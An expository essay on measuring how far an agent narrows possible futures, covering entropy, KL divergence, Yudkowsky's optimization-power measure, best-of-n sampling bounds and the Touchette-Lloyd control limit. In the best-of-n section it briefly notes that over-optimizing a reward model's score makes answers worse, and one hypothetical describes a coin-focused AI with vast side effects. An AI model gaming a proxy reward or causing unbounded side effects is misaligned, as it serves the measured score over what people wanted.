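# How far an agent can narrow possible futures: measures and physical limits

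## What it means to narrow possible futures

An agent that pursues a goal changes which futures are likely. A thermostat makes most room temperatures rare, and a strong chess player makes it rare for the opponent to win. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that tries to describe agents mathematically, usually call this optimization. *Optimization*, a reference page by the agent foundations group Dovetail, says that optimization "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space", but adds that researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. Control engineers study a related problem, how far a controller can reduce the uncertainty in a system's state. They use tools from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication.

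One reason to measure how far a system narrows possible futures is to compare optimizers that work on quite different problems. Another is to recognise optimizers. A ball that rolls into a valley also ends up in a small region, but Dovetail treats agents as the more dangerous kind of optimization because they are in some sense trying. A good measure might help to show whether an AI system steers strongly toward a goal. Some measures also have limits that no system can beat, however capable. For example, the physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd proved that each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce uncertainty by at most one extra bit.

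### A dial with eight positions

A dial has positions 0 to 7 arranged in a circle, so one step past 7 leads back to 0. Someone has spun it, and it is equally likely to rest at any position. Its resting position is the initial state X. An agent then takes an action A, and the dial ends at the outcome Y. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) uses the same model, with different letters, for controllers of every kind.

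The model also includes a policy and dynamics. The policy gives the probability that the agent chooses each A, given what it has observed of X. The dynamics give the probability of each Y, given X and A. In the simplest version of the dial, A is a number of steps and Y = X + A, counted around the circle.

A blind policy, which engineers call open-loop control, picks the action A independently of X. "Turn the dial three steps" is blind, and so is "roll a die and turn the dial that many steps". Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a hand brake, which does the same thing whatever the car is doing. A sighted policy, called closed-loop or feedback control, makes A depend on X, as in "read the position and turn the dial back to 0".

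How much the uncertainty changes depends on the dynamics as much as on the policy. Turning the dial by a fixed amount sends each starting position to a different end position, so the uncertainty stays the same. A spring that pulls every position to 0 removes all the uncertainty, even if no agent acts. A loose bearing that makes the dial slip adds uncertainty.

The last ingredient is the baseline, which is the distribution of Y expected without the agent or with a stated default action. If nobody touches the plain dial, it stays where the spin left it, so each position has a baseline probability of 1/8.

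### Uncertainty and information, in bits

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which state occurred:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

For the spun dial, the entropy is the sum of eight terms of 1/8 × 3, or 3 bits. Shannon showed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain and, for a given number of outcomes, highest when all are equally likely. So 3 bits is the maximum for eight positions. A dial that favours some positions has lower entropy. If it rests at 0 half the time, at 1 a quarter of the time, and at 2 and 3 an eighth of the time each, the entropy is 1.75 bits.

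Entropy can be understood through the game of twenty questions. The smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify X always lies between H(X) and H(X) + 1 (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023). Identifying the uniform dial's value takes three questions, each halving the possibilities. For the uneven dial, asking "is it 0?", then "is it 1?", then "is it 2?" takes exactly 1.75 questions on average.

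Conditional entropy, written H(X|S), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once S is known. Let S be a sensor that reports only whether the dial is in the lower half (0 to 3) or the upper half (4 to 7). Either report leaves four equally likely positions, so H(X|S) = 2 bits. A single observation can raise the uncertainty about a variable, but Shannon proved that knowing another variable never raises it on average. In an example equivalent to one from Polyanskiy and Wu, we flip two fair coins and record whether at least one shows heads. The record has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Learning that the second coin shows tails raises this to 1 bit, and learning that it shows heads lowers it to zero, so the average is half a bit.

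Mutual information is the drop from the first quantity to the second:

I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S)

The half-dial sensor carries 3 − 2 = 1 bit about the position. A second sensor gives the true position half the time and each of the two neighbouring positions a quarter of the time. Its error has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and since X is uniform, the sensor carries 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. A blind policy is therefore one with I(X;A) = 0, and for any other policy I(X;A) measures how much the action depends on X.

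An agent with the half-dial sensor can leave the dial alone when the report is "lower" and turn it four steps when the report is "upper". The dial then always ends between 0 and 3, so H(Y) = 2 bits. The entropy reduction, H(X) − H(Y), is 1 bit, and the agent used 1 bit of information to get it.

KL divergence (for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far one distribution P departs from another, Q:

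D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y)/Q(y))

Let Q be the uniform baseline and let P be the result of an agent that brings the dial to 0 or 1 with equal chance. D(P‖Q) then has two terms of 1/2 × log₂ 4 each, for a total of 2 bits. With the arguments reversed, D(Q‖P) is infinite, because the baseline produces positions that P rules out. Polyanskiy and Wu show that when Q is uniform over n outcomes, D(P‖Q) equals log₂ n − H(P). Departing from a uniform baseline is therefore the same as becoming predictable, which is probably one reason people conflate the two. On any other baseline, an agent can depart from the baseline without becoming more predictable.

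A channel is any rule that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. Shannon's simplest example is a teletype with 32 symbols and no noise, which carries 5 bits per symbol. The dynamics also form a channel, from action to outcome. If the dial starts at a known position and turns without slipping, the agent can put it anywhere, and the capacity is 3 bits. Suppose instead that the dial slips, landing where the agent aimed half the time and one step to each side a quarter of the time. The slip leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the outcome Y whatever the agent does, and H(Y) cannot exceed 3 bits, so the capacity is 1.5 bits. The agent reaches this capacity by aiming at all eight positions equally often. It gets 1 bit through if it aims only at 0 and 4, equally often, and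 none if it always aims at 0.

All these quantities obey the data processing inequality, which means that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If a sensor reports which of four neighbouring pairs the dial is in, its report carries 2 bits about X, and nothing an agent computes from the report alone can carry more. If the agent rounds the report to "lower" or "upper", the result may carry less. The inequality applies only when the agent learns about X solely through the report, so a second look at the dial can add information. Under a version of the same rule, passing two distributions through the same process cannot increase the KL divergence between them.

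### Four things that are easy to confuse

"Narrowing the future" can mean at least four things, and each has its own measure.

The first is making the outcome predictable, which entropy reduction measures. Whether an outcome is predictable depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose the dial rests at 0, and an agent turns it a random number of steps and writes the number down. Anyone who reads the note knows Y exactly, so H(Y|A) = 0. But H(Y) is 3 bits, and nothing has become more stable. Touchette and Lloyd insist that control has to lower the entropy of the outcome itself. They also treat entropy as only one criterion among several. An engineer may care instead about energy use or closeness to a target distribution, and one who wants to mix a fluid wants to increase entropy.

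An outcome can also be good according to some preference. Entropy doesn't measure this, since relabelling the positions leaves it unchanged. Measuring it requires an ordering, which *Order-theoretic optimization* describes as a relation that ranks any two different states and is transitive, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, used such an ordering to measure optimization in bits, based on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A smaller share gives more bits. In an example from the essay *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second best of eight outcomes scores log₂ (8/2) = 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good.

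An agent may also be able to choose among many outcomes. The channel capacity from its actions to later states, which the literature on agents calls empowerment, measures this ability. It describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. This ability also depends on what the agent can see. An agent that cannot see the freshly spun dial has no choice over where the dial ends up, because every turn leaves all eight positions equally likely.

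Finally, an agent may change what would have happened anyway. KL divergence from the baseline measures that.

Suppose the agent ranks the positions from 0, the best, to 7, the worst. The table shows the score in bits for four versions of the spun dial. In the preference column, all eight positions count equally, and the scores in the choice column are for an agent that sees where the dial starts.

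| Version of the dial | Predictable | Good | Choice | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spring pulls it to 7 whatever the agent does | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A spring pulls it to 0 whatever the agent does | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No spring; the agent turns it to 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No spring; the agent leaves it alone | 0 | depends on the spin | 3 | 0 |

In the top row, the outcome is as predictable as possible, but it is also the worst one available, the agent had no influence over it, and it would have happened anyway. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a coin that always lands heads. We don't need to suppose that the coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is a shorter description. The bottom row shows the reverse case, an agent that has full control over the dial but doesn't use it.

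### The outcome space and the baseline

In the second row, the spring brings about the best of eight positions, which scores 3 bits if all eight count equally. But with this spring in place, position 0 was certain from the start, so the same outcome scores 0 bits against that baseline. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a figure in bits means little unless its author states the baseline.

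The baseline can also make some outcomes more likely than others. Suppose the dial is worn and comes to rest at 0 half the time and at each other position one time in fourteen. An agent that reliably sets it to 0 departs from the baseline by 1 bit. An agent that reliably sets it to 1 departs by log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, though the two tasks seem to take the same amount of work.

The choice of outcome space matters just as much. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world survives. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit must move elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The agent has narrowed the future by one bit if the outcome space contains only the switch, but total entropy has not fallen if it also contains the photon. On this account, optimization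 is possible because agents care about the switch and not about the photon.

A coarse outcome space can also hide a change completely. An agent that turns the dial three steps after every spin alters every outcome, but the distribution of Y is still uniform and its divergence from the baseline is zero. The change shows up only if each outcome records where the spin left the dial as well as where the dial ended up.

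Some readers take this as an objection to the whole approach. In the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argues that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Another worries that an agent would stop counting as an optimizer to someone who already knows how it works, because nothing it does would surprise them. The reply there is that the surprise is relative to the hypothesis that no optimizer is present, and an observer can calculate it even while knowing that one is.

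That reply seems right about the second worry, but it does not address the first. We still have to specify what the world would look like without the optimizer. For a machine in a laboratory this is often easy, because we can switch the agent off, run the system many times and count the outcomes. We cannot do that for an event that happens only once, so the baseline is a modelling assumption, which can change the answer by as many bits as the agent does.

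## Counting how far an outcome beats the baseline

To count bits of optimization, we make three choices and then do one calculation:

1. List the possible outcomes.
2. Rank them by the agent's preferences.
3. Give each outcome a baseline probability.
4. Add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total.

For an outcome y and a baseline P₀, the score is

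bits(y) = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as y)

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* scores an outcome, in bits, by how rarely the baseline does at least as well. Each extra bit means that the baseline does this well half as often. If it would take about a million random tries to find something as good, the outcome scores log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* takes this example from the wiki of the forum LessWrong.

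An action may lead to several outcomes, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores it by the average of their scores. On the spun dial, where 0 is the best position and 7 the worst, an agent scores 2.5 bits if it leaves the dial at 0 (3 bits) half the time and at 1 (2 bits) the other half.

A dial with no agent acting on it averages about 1.1 bits, because the spin sometimes lands on a good position by luck and no outcome scores below zero. With a continuous range of outcomes and no ties, the average is 1.44 bits. It is therefore safer to compare an agent's score with the baseline's own average than with zero.

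Scores can also add up across separate systems. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a machine that scores 3 bits for solving a puzzle with eight states. If it solves the puzzle twice, it scores 6 bits, though it has not become any stronger. The commenter suggested separating the optimization a system has exerted so far from the amount we expect on each attempt. The total also depends on how we rank combined outcomes. Two dials that both end at position 1 score 2 + 2 = 4 bits if another pair of positions counts as at least as good only when neither dial does worse. If we rank pairs by the sum of their positions, six of the 64 pairs are at least as good, and the score is 3.4 bits.

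### Splitting the bad outcomes

Yudkowsky allowed that, for a finite list of outcomes, we could count them all equally. The score then depends on how finely we describe failure. Suppose an agent sets the dial to 0, the best of eight positions, which scores 3 bits. If we also record, whenever the dial misses 0, which of 1,000 scratches on the rim is nearest the top, the seven bad outcomes become 7,000. There is still only one good outcome, so the same act now scores log₂ 7,001, or 12.8 bits.

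Splitting every outcome into equally many parts would have left the score at 3 bits. But lopsided lists are common. One of Yudkowsky's commenters gave the example of searching for a program that compresses the human genome. Searching all programs under ten gigabytes is probably no harder than searching all those under one. But the larger list contains vastly more useless programs, and if we count every program equally, the same solution scores about 72 billion bits higher.

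Using probabilities as the baseline removes this problem. If an untouched dial lands on 0 one time in eight, it still does so after we divide the other outcomes into 7,000 kinds, so the score stays at 3 bits. Where we can, we should therefore estimate how often the system would do this well without the agent, rather than count descriptions.

### Objections to Yudkowsky's measure

Several readers objected that the score ignores how hard a result is to reach. One compared an optimizer that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest peak among many. If the landscapes are the same size, both may score the same, though the second seems more capable. Yudkowsky replied that the score measures the size of the target, and that how hard a search is depends on who is searching. If a task required no optimization once a reliable method existed, then playing checkers would require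 none, because a program can now play it perfectly from the opening position.

Yudkowsky offered the checkers remark as an absurd consequence of the objection, not as a flaw in the measure. Another commenter called the checkers program the "maximally powerful" optimizer for that game. That is right on Yudkowsky's definition, because the score compares the program's results with a baseline such as random play, regardless of how the program finds its moves.

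One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared two tasks. The first is to find the number y that makes x + y equal z, which takes one subtraction. The second is to find values that make a long logical formula true, which no known method can always do quickly. If one answer in 2¹⁰⁰ works in each case, both solvers score 100 bits. The score therefore cannot distinguish a pocket calculator from a machine that could solve an enormous range of hard problems.

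Yudkowsky answered a similar example by saying that a task looks easy to us when we immediately see a short program that does it. To someone who could only test random answers, the two tasks above would be equally hard. Yudkowsky concluded that how impressive a solution seems to humans is a more complicated quantity, which we should build from the simpler score. The score measures the outcome, so we need something else to measure the skill behind it.

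The formula also leaves out the resources a search uses, so an exhaustive search with unlimited time gets the highest possible score. One reply was to score a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, so that an exhaustive search that runs out of time scores zero. This solves the problem, but the score then describes a system in particular circumstances rather than an algorithm. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then achieve things that Einstein could not, which raises the person's score without making them more intelligent.

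Another complaint is that a result may be very hard to find but hardly any better. An AI whose solution is 10,000 bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, "is not one to fear", according to the same essay. A commenter attributed this to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level and another hundred bits can add very little. I think both are right. The score measures how narrow the target is, so anyone who cares about the size of the effect has to measure that too.

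An AI can also score low while changing the world a great deal. Suppose its only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. It can score at most about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a giant structure around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone, because nearly all of its effect on the world falls outside the outcome space.

The last objection, which is correct, is that a high score alone isn't enough to infer that an optimizer is present. We need the probability of the outcome with an optimizer as well as without one. Yudkowsky wanted a high score to count as evidence of an optimizer because the outcome would be surprising without one, and a commenter compared this to a common mistake with p-values. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe an outcome worth 10 bits. The baseline does this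 well only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimizer would never do this badly, so the outcome is evidence against one.

### Using utility as well as rank

A ranking does not measure how much better one outcome is than another. Getting the second-best of three outcomes seems like more of an achievement if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. To reflect this we need a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the preferences it represents, so it should not change a good measure either.

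*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome upwards. It then replaces the baseline probability of an outcome at least this good with the share of the baseline's expected utility that such outcomes contribute. If the dial's utility is 7 at position 0, 6 at position 1, and so on down to 0 at position 7, the eight utilities sum to 28. Position 0 contributes 7/28 of the total, so it scores 2 bits. Positions 0 and 1 together contribute 13/28, so position 1 scores 1.1 bits.

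The measure passes the rescaling test but depends on outcomes that can never happen. If we add a ninth position with utility −1,000 and probability zero, the score rises under the formula the essay describes, to 3.0 bits for position 0 and 2.0 for position 1. All the real outcomes are now almost equally good compared with the impossible one, so the measure turns back into Yudkowsky's. The essay states instead that an addition of this kind can make the score arbitrarily low. An impossible outcome should not change the score in either direction, so the essay is right to reject the measure.

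John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) uses codes instead. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to likelier events. Wentworth's example is a code designed for a world that probably contains a house. In that code, a pile of lumber takes more bits to describe than a finished house, so a builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

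To build such a code from any utility function, we first turn the utilities into a goal distribution G, the distribution of outcomes that the agent is trying to bring about:

G(y) = 2^u(y) / Z

Here Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code then uses −log₂ G(y) bits to describe y, which equals log₂ Z − u(y). Each extra unit of utility therefore shortens the description by one bit, and an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the average length. This average is the cross-entropy of the actual distribution P and the goal distribution G, and it splits into two parts:

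average length = H(P) + D(P‖G)

An agent can shorten the average description by making the outcome more predictable or by bringing its distribution closer to G. If the entropy is fixed, the agent can only do the second. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* also shows how to restate other problems so that the entropy is fixed. For example, if an agent chooses whether a coin flip or a die roll decides the result, we can treat both as always happening and include both in the description of the world. The total entropy is then the same whichever the agent picks.

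On the dial, Z is 255. Descriptions of the untouched dial average 4.5 bits, made up of 3 bits of entropy and 1.5 of divergence from G. The agent that ends at 0 or 1 equally often lowers the average to 1.5 bits, made up of 1 bit of entropy and 0.5 of divergence. This 3-bit reduction exactly equals the agent's gain in expected utility, from 3.5 to 6.5.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that this is also the problem with using these bits to measure optimization. If we double every utility, the preferences stay the same but the saving becomes 6 bits. Wentworth showed that maximizing utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a certain code. This is an interesting way to think about goals, but it does not give a natural unit, because our choice of scale for u sets the unit.

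Commenters raised two further problems. The first is that some goals hardly shrink the set of possible worlds. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and someone dislikes a random quarter of them and is equally happy with the rest. Reaching a state they like narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, however much they care. Wentworth called this a feature, because the target is large and easy to hit, and satisfying the preference takes very little from other agents. The second problem is that the measure ignores effort. Ten heavy rocks can fill the top row or the bottom row of a wall with 100 cubby-holes. Either arrangement is one of about 17 trillion, or 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth replied that the energy could have been used to achieve something elsewhere, so a full description of the world has to include it. This seems reasonable, but we would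 then have to specify what else the energy could have done, which makes the outcome space much larger.

The commenter Daniel Kokotajlo asked what happens when utility has no upper limit, as when an agent wants as many paperclips as possible. The sum Z may then be infinite, which would make every description infinitely long. Wentworth answered that the differences in length can still be finite, and only those differences affect what the agent chooses. Another commenter noted that the cross-entropy is also one of two terms in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's "expected free energy". The other term rewards gathering information.

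### One dial under four measures

The table gives the average score in bits for five ways of handling the spun dial, with a uniform baseline and the utilities above. "Description saved" is the reduction in average length under the goal distribution's code.

| What the agent does | Yudkowsky's measure | Utility-weighted | Description saved | KL divergence from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dial alone | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
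| Sets it to 0 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Sets it to 0 or 1, equally often | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Sets it to 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sets it to 7 | 0 | 0 | −3.5 | 3 |

KL divergence ignores preferences, so it ranks the fourth agent above the third, although the third gets better results. The fourth always picks the same position, which departs further from the baseline. Yudkowsky's measure puts the agents in a sensible order but gives no negative scores, so an agent that reliably produces the worst outcome looks merely ineffective. The description saved can be negative, but its size depends on the scale of the utilities. Yudkowsky's measure is probably the best of the four for comparing quite different systems by how rarely the baseline does as well as they do. KL divergence is more useful for proving limits, because it obeys the data processing inequality.

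### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling is a common way to improve a language model's answers. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second program called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The natural baseline is a single answer from the same model.

Suppose for now that no two answers ever tie. Let v be the share of single answers that score below a given answer. For a single answer, v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n·vⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·vⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and since ln v averages −1/n, the result is

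D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 1,000, D is 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits.

Yudkowsky's measure gives a higher figure. An answer's score in nats is −ln(1 − v), which for a single answer follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best of n answers has the largest of n such scores, which averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 1,000 the sum is 7.49 nats, or 10.8 bits. A single answer averages about 1.4 bits by luck, and subtracting those still leaves 9.4. On either measure, doubling a large n adds only about one bit. A million samples reach 18.5 bits of KL divergence and 20.8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure.

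The formula for D is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had treated it as exact for several years. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The best of n is the better answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 1,000, the formula is too high by 7.5 bits.

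The formula fails when samples repeat. If no single answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, so the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. With a thousand samples, δ must be below about five in a billion for this bound to guarantee an error under 0.01 nats. A long essay probably meets this condition, but a multiple-choice answer does not. If the best answer has a baseline probability of 1%, a thousand samples almost always include it, and the divergence stays at about 6.6 bits even if we draw more.

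Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, found that the formula is exact when every answer has its own reward and the reward has a continuous and strictly increasing distribution, which requires infinitely many possible answers. The proof starts from the largest of n exponential variables, whose divergence from a single one is exactly D. Turning those variables into rewards and then into answers can only reduce the divergence, by the data processing inequality, and leaves it unchanged if every step is reversible. A real model that writes answers of limited length has finitely many possible answers, so the formula gives only an upper bound. Mroueh also extended the bound to some cases in which different answers share a reward.

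Beirami and colleagues proposed two practical estimates of the divergence, both based on ε, the baseline probability of the answer that the system selected. The simpler one is the logarithm of (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε, averaged over many runs. It gives the correct 1 bit in the example with two answers, but it is too high by almost 1 nat when every answer is very unlikely. The second estimate corrects this. They conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this.

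Mroueh also proved that if the baseline rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2D), where D is the divergence in nats. A thousand samples can therefore raise it by at most 3.4σ, and doubling that limit takes four times the divergence. All of this concerns the reward model's score. In earlier experiments that Mroueh discusses, raising this score too far made answers worse by the standard it was supposed to predict. An answer may therefore have many bits of optimization toward the measured reward but very few toward what people wanted.

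### Rare-valid lift

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes measuring intelligence by how much a system raises the probability of futures that are rare but valid. The test of validity depends on the subject. It could be whether an event is physically possible, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a program passes its unit tests. Without such a test, a system could score well by producing noise, since any particular string of random letters is very improbable.

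The measure starts with a set V of valid futures whose total baseline probability is a small number δ. If the system raises that probability to p, the rare-valid lift is

lift = (p − δ)/δ

A system that changes nothing has a lift of 0, and one that makes V certain has a lift of about 1/δ. The logarithm of (lift + 1) is the logarithm of p/δ. When p = 1, this logarithm equals Yudkowsky's score for an agent that ranks everything in V above everything else.

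Any lift requires the system to depart from the baseline by a minimum amount. If we record only whether the future falls in V, the data processing inequality gives

D(P‖P₀) ≥ p log₂(p/δ) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − δ))

Suppose an agent raises the probability of an outcome from one in a million to one in two. The first term is 9.5 bits, because the probability grows by a factor of 500,000, or 18.9 bits, but the agent succeeds only half the time. The second term is −0.5 bits, so the agent must depart from the baseline by at least 9.0 bits. It reaches this minimum if it leaves the relative probabilities inside V unchanged, and also those outside V.

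Chattopadhyay also argues that a high lift requires a system to simulate a world that includes itself. The main theorem uses fidelity, the share of V, weighted by baseline probability, that the system's internal simulation identifies as something the system can aim for. If a policy makes each identified future at most α times as likely and makes the missed ones no likelier, the lift within the simulation is at most (α − 1) × fidelity. With α = 101 and a fidelity of 0.3, that lift cannot exceed 30. A second theorem, a near-converse, shows that if a policy makes the identified futures at least α times as likely and the missed ones at least β times as likely, the lift is at least α × fidelity + β × (1 − fidelity) − 1.

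These theorems are correct, but they don't prove enough to support the argument. Both take weighted averages over the identified and missed parts of V, and the first assumes that missed futures become no likelier. A spring that pulls the dial to 0 makes that position eight times as likely as it is on the plain dial, without simulating anything. The theorem doesn't cover such a system, so it doesn't show that everything with a high lift models itself. A system can also identify a set of futures without modeling itself.

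Chattopadhyay considers a system that aims at too large a set. It multiplies the probability of everything in V by α, but does the same for some invalid futures with a total baseline probability of e. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so α is at most 1/(δ + e). If δ is one in a million and e is nine in a million, the system can raise the probability of V to at most 0.1. The paper also counts the entropy produced by dealing with the mistakes, which depends on how the system stores and erases them. A further theorem limits how far a system can shift the balance between events that produce entropy and events that reduce it, and this limit is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

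The paper then scores human writing and GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. It uses an existing estimate of about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences of 3 to 20 words, and treats them all as equally likely. It assumes a target of 10 million exemplary sentences, 5,000 from each of 2,000 great works, so the target's baseline probability is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Chattopadhyay assumes that an expert human who sets out to write such a sentence always succeeds, which gives a lift of 5 × 10¹⁴, or 48.8 bits.

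The figure for GPT-5 comes from the entropy of its prose. The estimated entropy averaged 0.74 bits per character over 197 long samples, against 0.77 for 4,341 texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. The difference over 100 characters is 3 bits, so Chattopadhyay treats GPT-5 as one-eighth as likely as the human to hit the target. GPT-5's lift is then 6.25 × 10¹³, or 45.8 bits.

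I would not read much into the comparison. Nobody measured how often GPT-5, or a human, writes an exemplary sentence. The calculation assumes that a writer whose text varies less writes such sentences less often, but a writer can be more predictable without being worse. Chattopadhyay describes the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate and sets the correction for these errors to zero. The 3-bit gap is also small next to the uncertainty in the inputs. Entropy across the Gutenberg texts had a standard deviation of 0.12 bits per character, or 12 bits over 100 characters. Using the median texts instead of the means widens the gap to 4 bits, and using 200-character sentences would widen it to 6.

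The baseline and the validity test have much larger effects. If the baseline were random strings of 100 letters and spaces, the expert human would score about 452 bits instead of 49. If the baseline were GPT-5's own output, GPT-5 would score zero by definition. Changing the target from 10 million sentences to 1 million or 100 million moves the human score by 3.3 bits either way, which is more than the gap between the human and GPT-5. If every interpretable sentence counted as part of the target, the paper's baseline would already be certain to hit it, so neither writer could have any lift. Chattopadhyay accepts that the measure has no meaning until someone specifies these choices. They are fairly easy to defend for a program that has to pass fixed tests, or for a controller whose machine we can run without it, but for good prose they determine most of the answer.

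## Bounding entropy reduction by what the agent knows

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby published an early limit on control, the law of requisite variety. He described control as a game on a table. A disturbance sets the row, a regulator then selects a column based on that row, and the entry at that row and column is the outcome. The regulator's goal is as few different outcomes as possible.

Suppose no column contains the same outcome twice. If there are three columns, any one outcome appears at most three times in the table, so it can cover at most three rows. With nine rows, at least three different outcomes must therefore occur, however well the regulator plays. In bits, the law is

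log₂ (outcomes) ≥ log₂ (disturbances) − log₂ (responses)

On the spun dial, the disturbance is the starting position and the response is the number of steps the agent turns the dial. An agent that can turn it only zero or four steps must leave at least 8/2 = 4 possible final positions, or 2 bits of entropy. The agent with the half-dial sensor left exactly 2 bits, so no agent can do better with those two turns.

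Ashby stressed that this is a fact about tables rather than matter, so no new device could overturn it. The regulator also needs information to identify the disturbance's row. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, and each division's manoeuvres take a million bits a day to describe. Ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute, at 2 bits a letter, for eight hours a day. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of what the general would need to answer every manoeuvre with its own reply. The general can also issue only 360,000 bits of orders a day, by dictating 500 bits a minute for twelve hours.

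Ashby summed up the law by saying that only variety can destroy variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on the principle, correctly objects that variety can also fall by itself, as when something buffers a disturbance. Ashby's own mathematics allowed for this. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls by a factor of k, which reduces variety by log₂ k bits. The page's example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet copes with many kinds of food and poison. This example is weaker than it looks, because a bacterium that makes this choice a thousand times has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of responses.

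Ashby also proved a version for entropies. With X as the disturbance, A as the response and Y as the outcome, it amounts to

H(Y) ≥ H(X) − I(X;A) − K

where K allows for uncertainty that would disappear even if the response never changed. Ashby simply assumed a value for K. The later theorem shows how to calculate it from the dynamics.

### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

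H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

Here B, the best blind reduction, is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy could achieve from any initial distribution. An agent that reduces entropy by more than B must choose actions that depend on the initial state, and I(X;A) must be at least as large as the excess.

Two facts make B easier to find. First, a blind policy gains nothing by choosing at random, as Touchette and Lloyd proved in their 2004 paper. Random choice adds uncertainty about which action the agent took, so some fixed action always does at least as well. We can therefore check the actions one at a time.

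The second fact applies when the dynamics involve no chance. In that case B is log₂ m, where m is the largest number of initial states that a single action sends to the same outcome. The entropy lost is the uncertainty about which initial state produced the outcome, and with at most m candidates this cannot exceed log₂ m. A blind policy reaches the limit if it takes that action when the initial state is equally likely to be any of those m states. Ashby subtracted the same quantity, written log₂ k, for repeated entries in a column. On the plain dial, every turn sends different positions to different positions, so m = 1 and B = 0. If a spring pulls all eight positions to 0, then m = 8 and B = 3 bits.

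### The proof

The 2000 proof adds imaginary surroundings to the system so that the total entropy stays constant, and then accounts for where the entropy goes. The 2004 proof is easier to follow and shows when the limit is exact. It treats a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones:

1. Pick an action a and look only at the runs in which the agent took it. The initial states in these runs have the distribution P(x|a). This can differ from P(x), because the agent's choice may depend on x.
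2. Within this group the action never varies, so the outcomes are exactly those of a blind policy that always takes a and starts from P(x|a). No blind policy reduces entropy by more than B, so H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ B.
3. Average this over all the actions, weighting each by how often the agent takes it. The result is H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
4. Knowing the action cannot raise the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Together with step 3, this gives H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
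5. Subtract both sides from H(X). Since H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X;A), the result is H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

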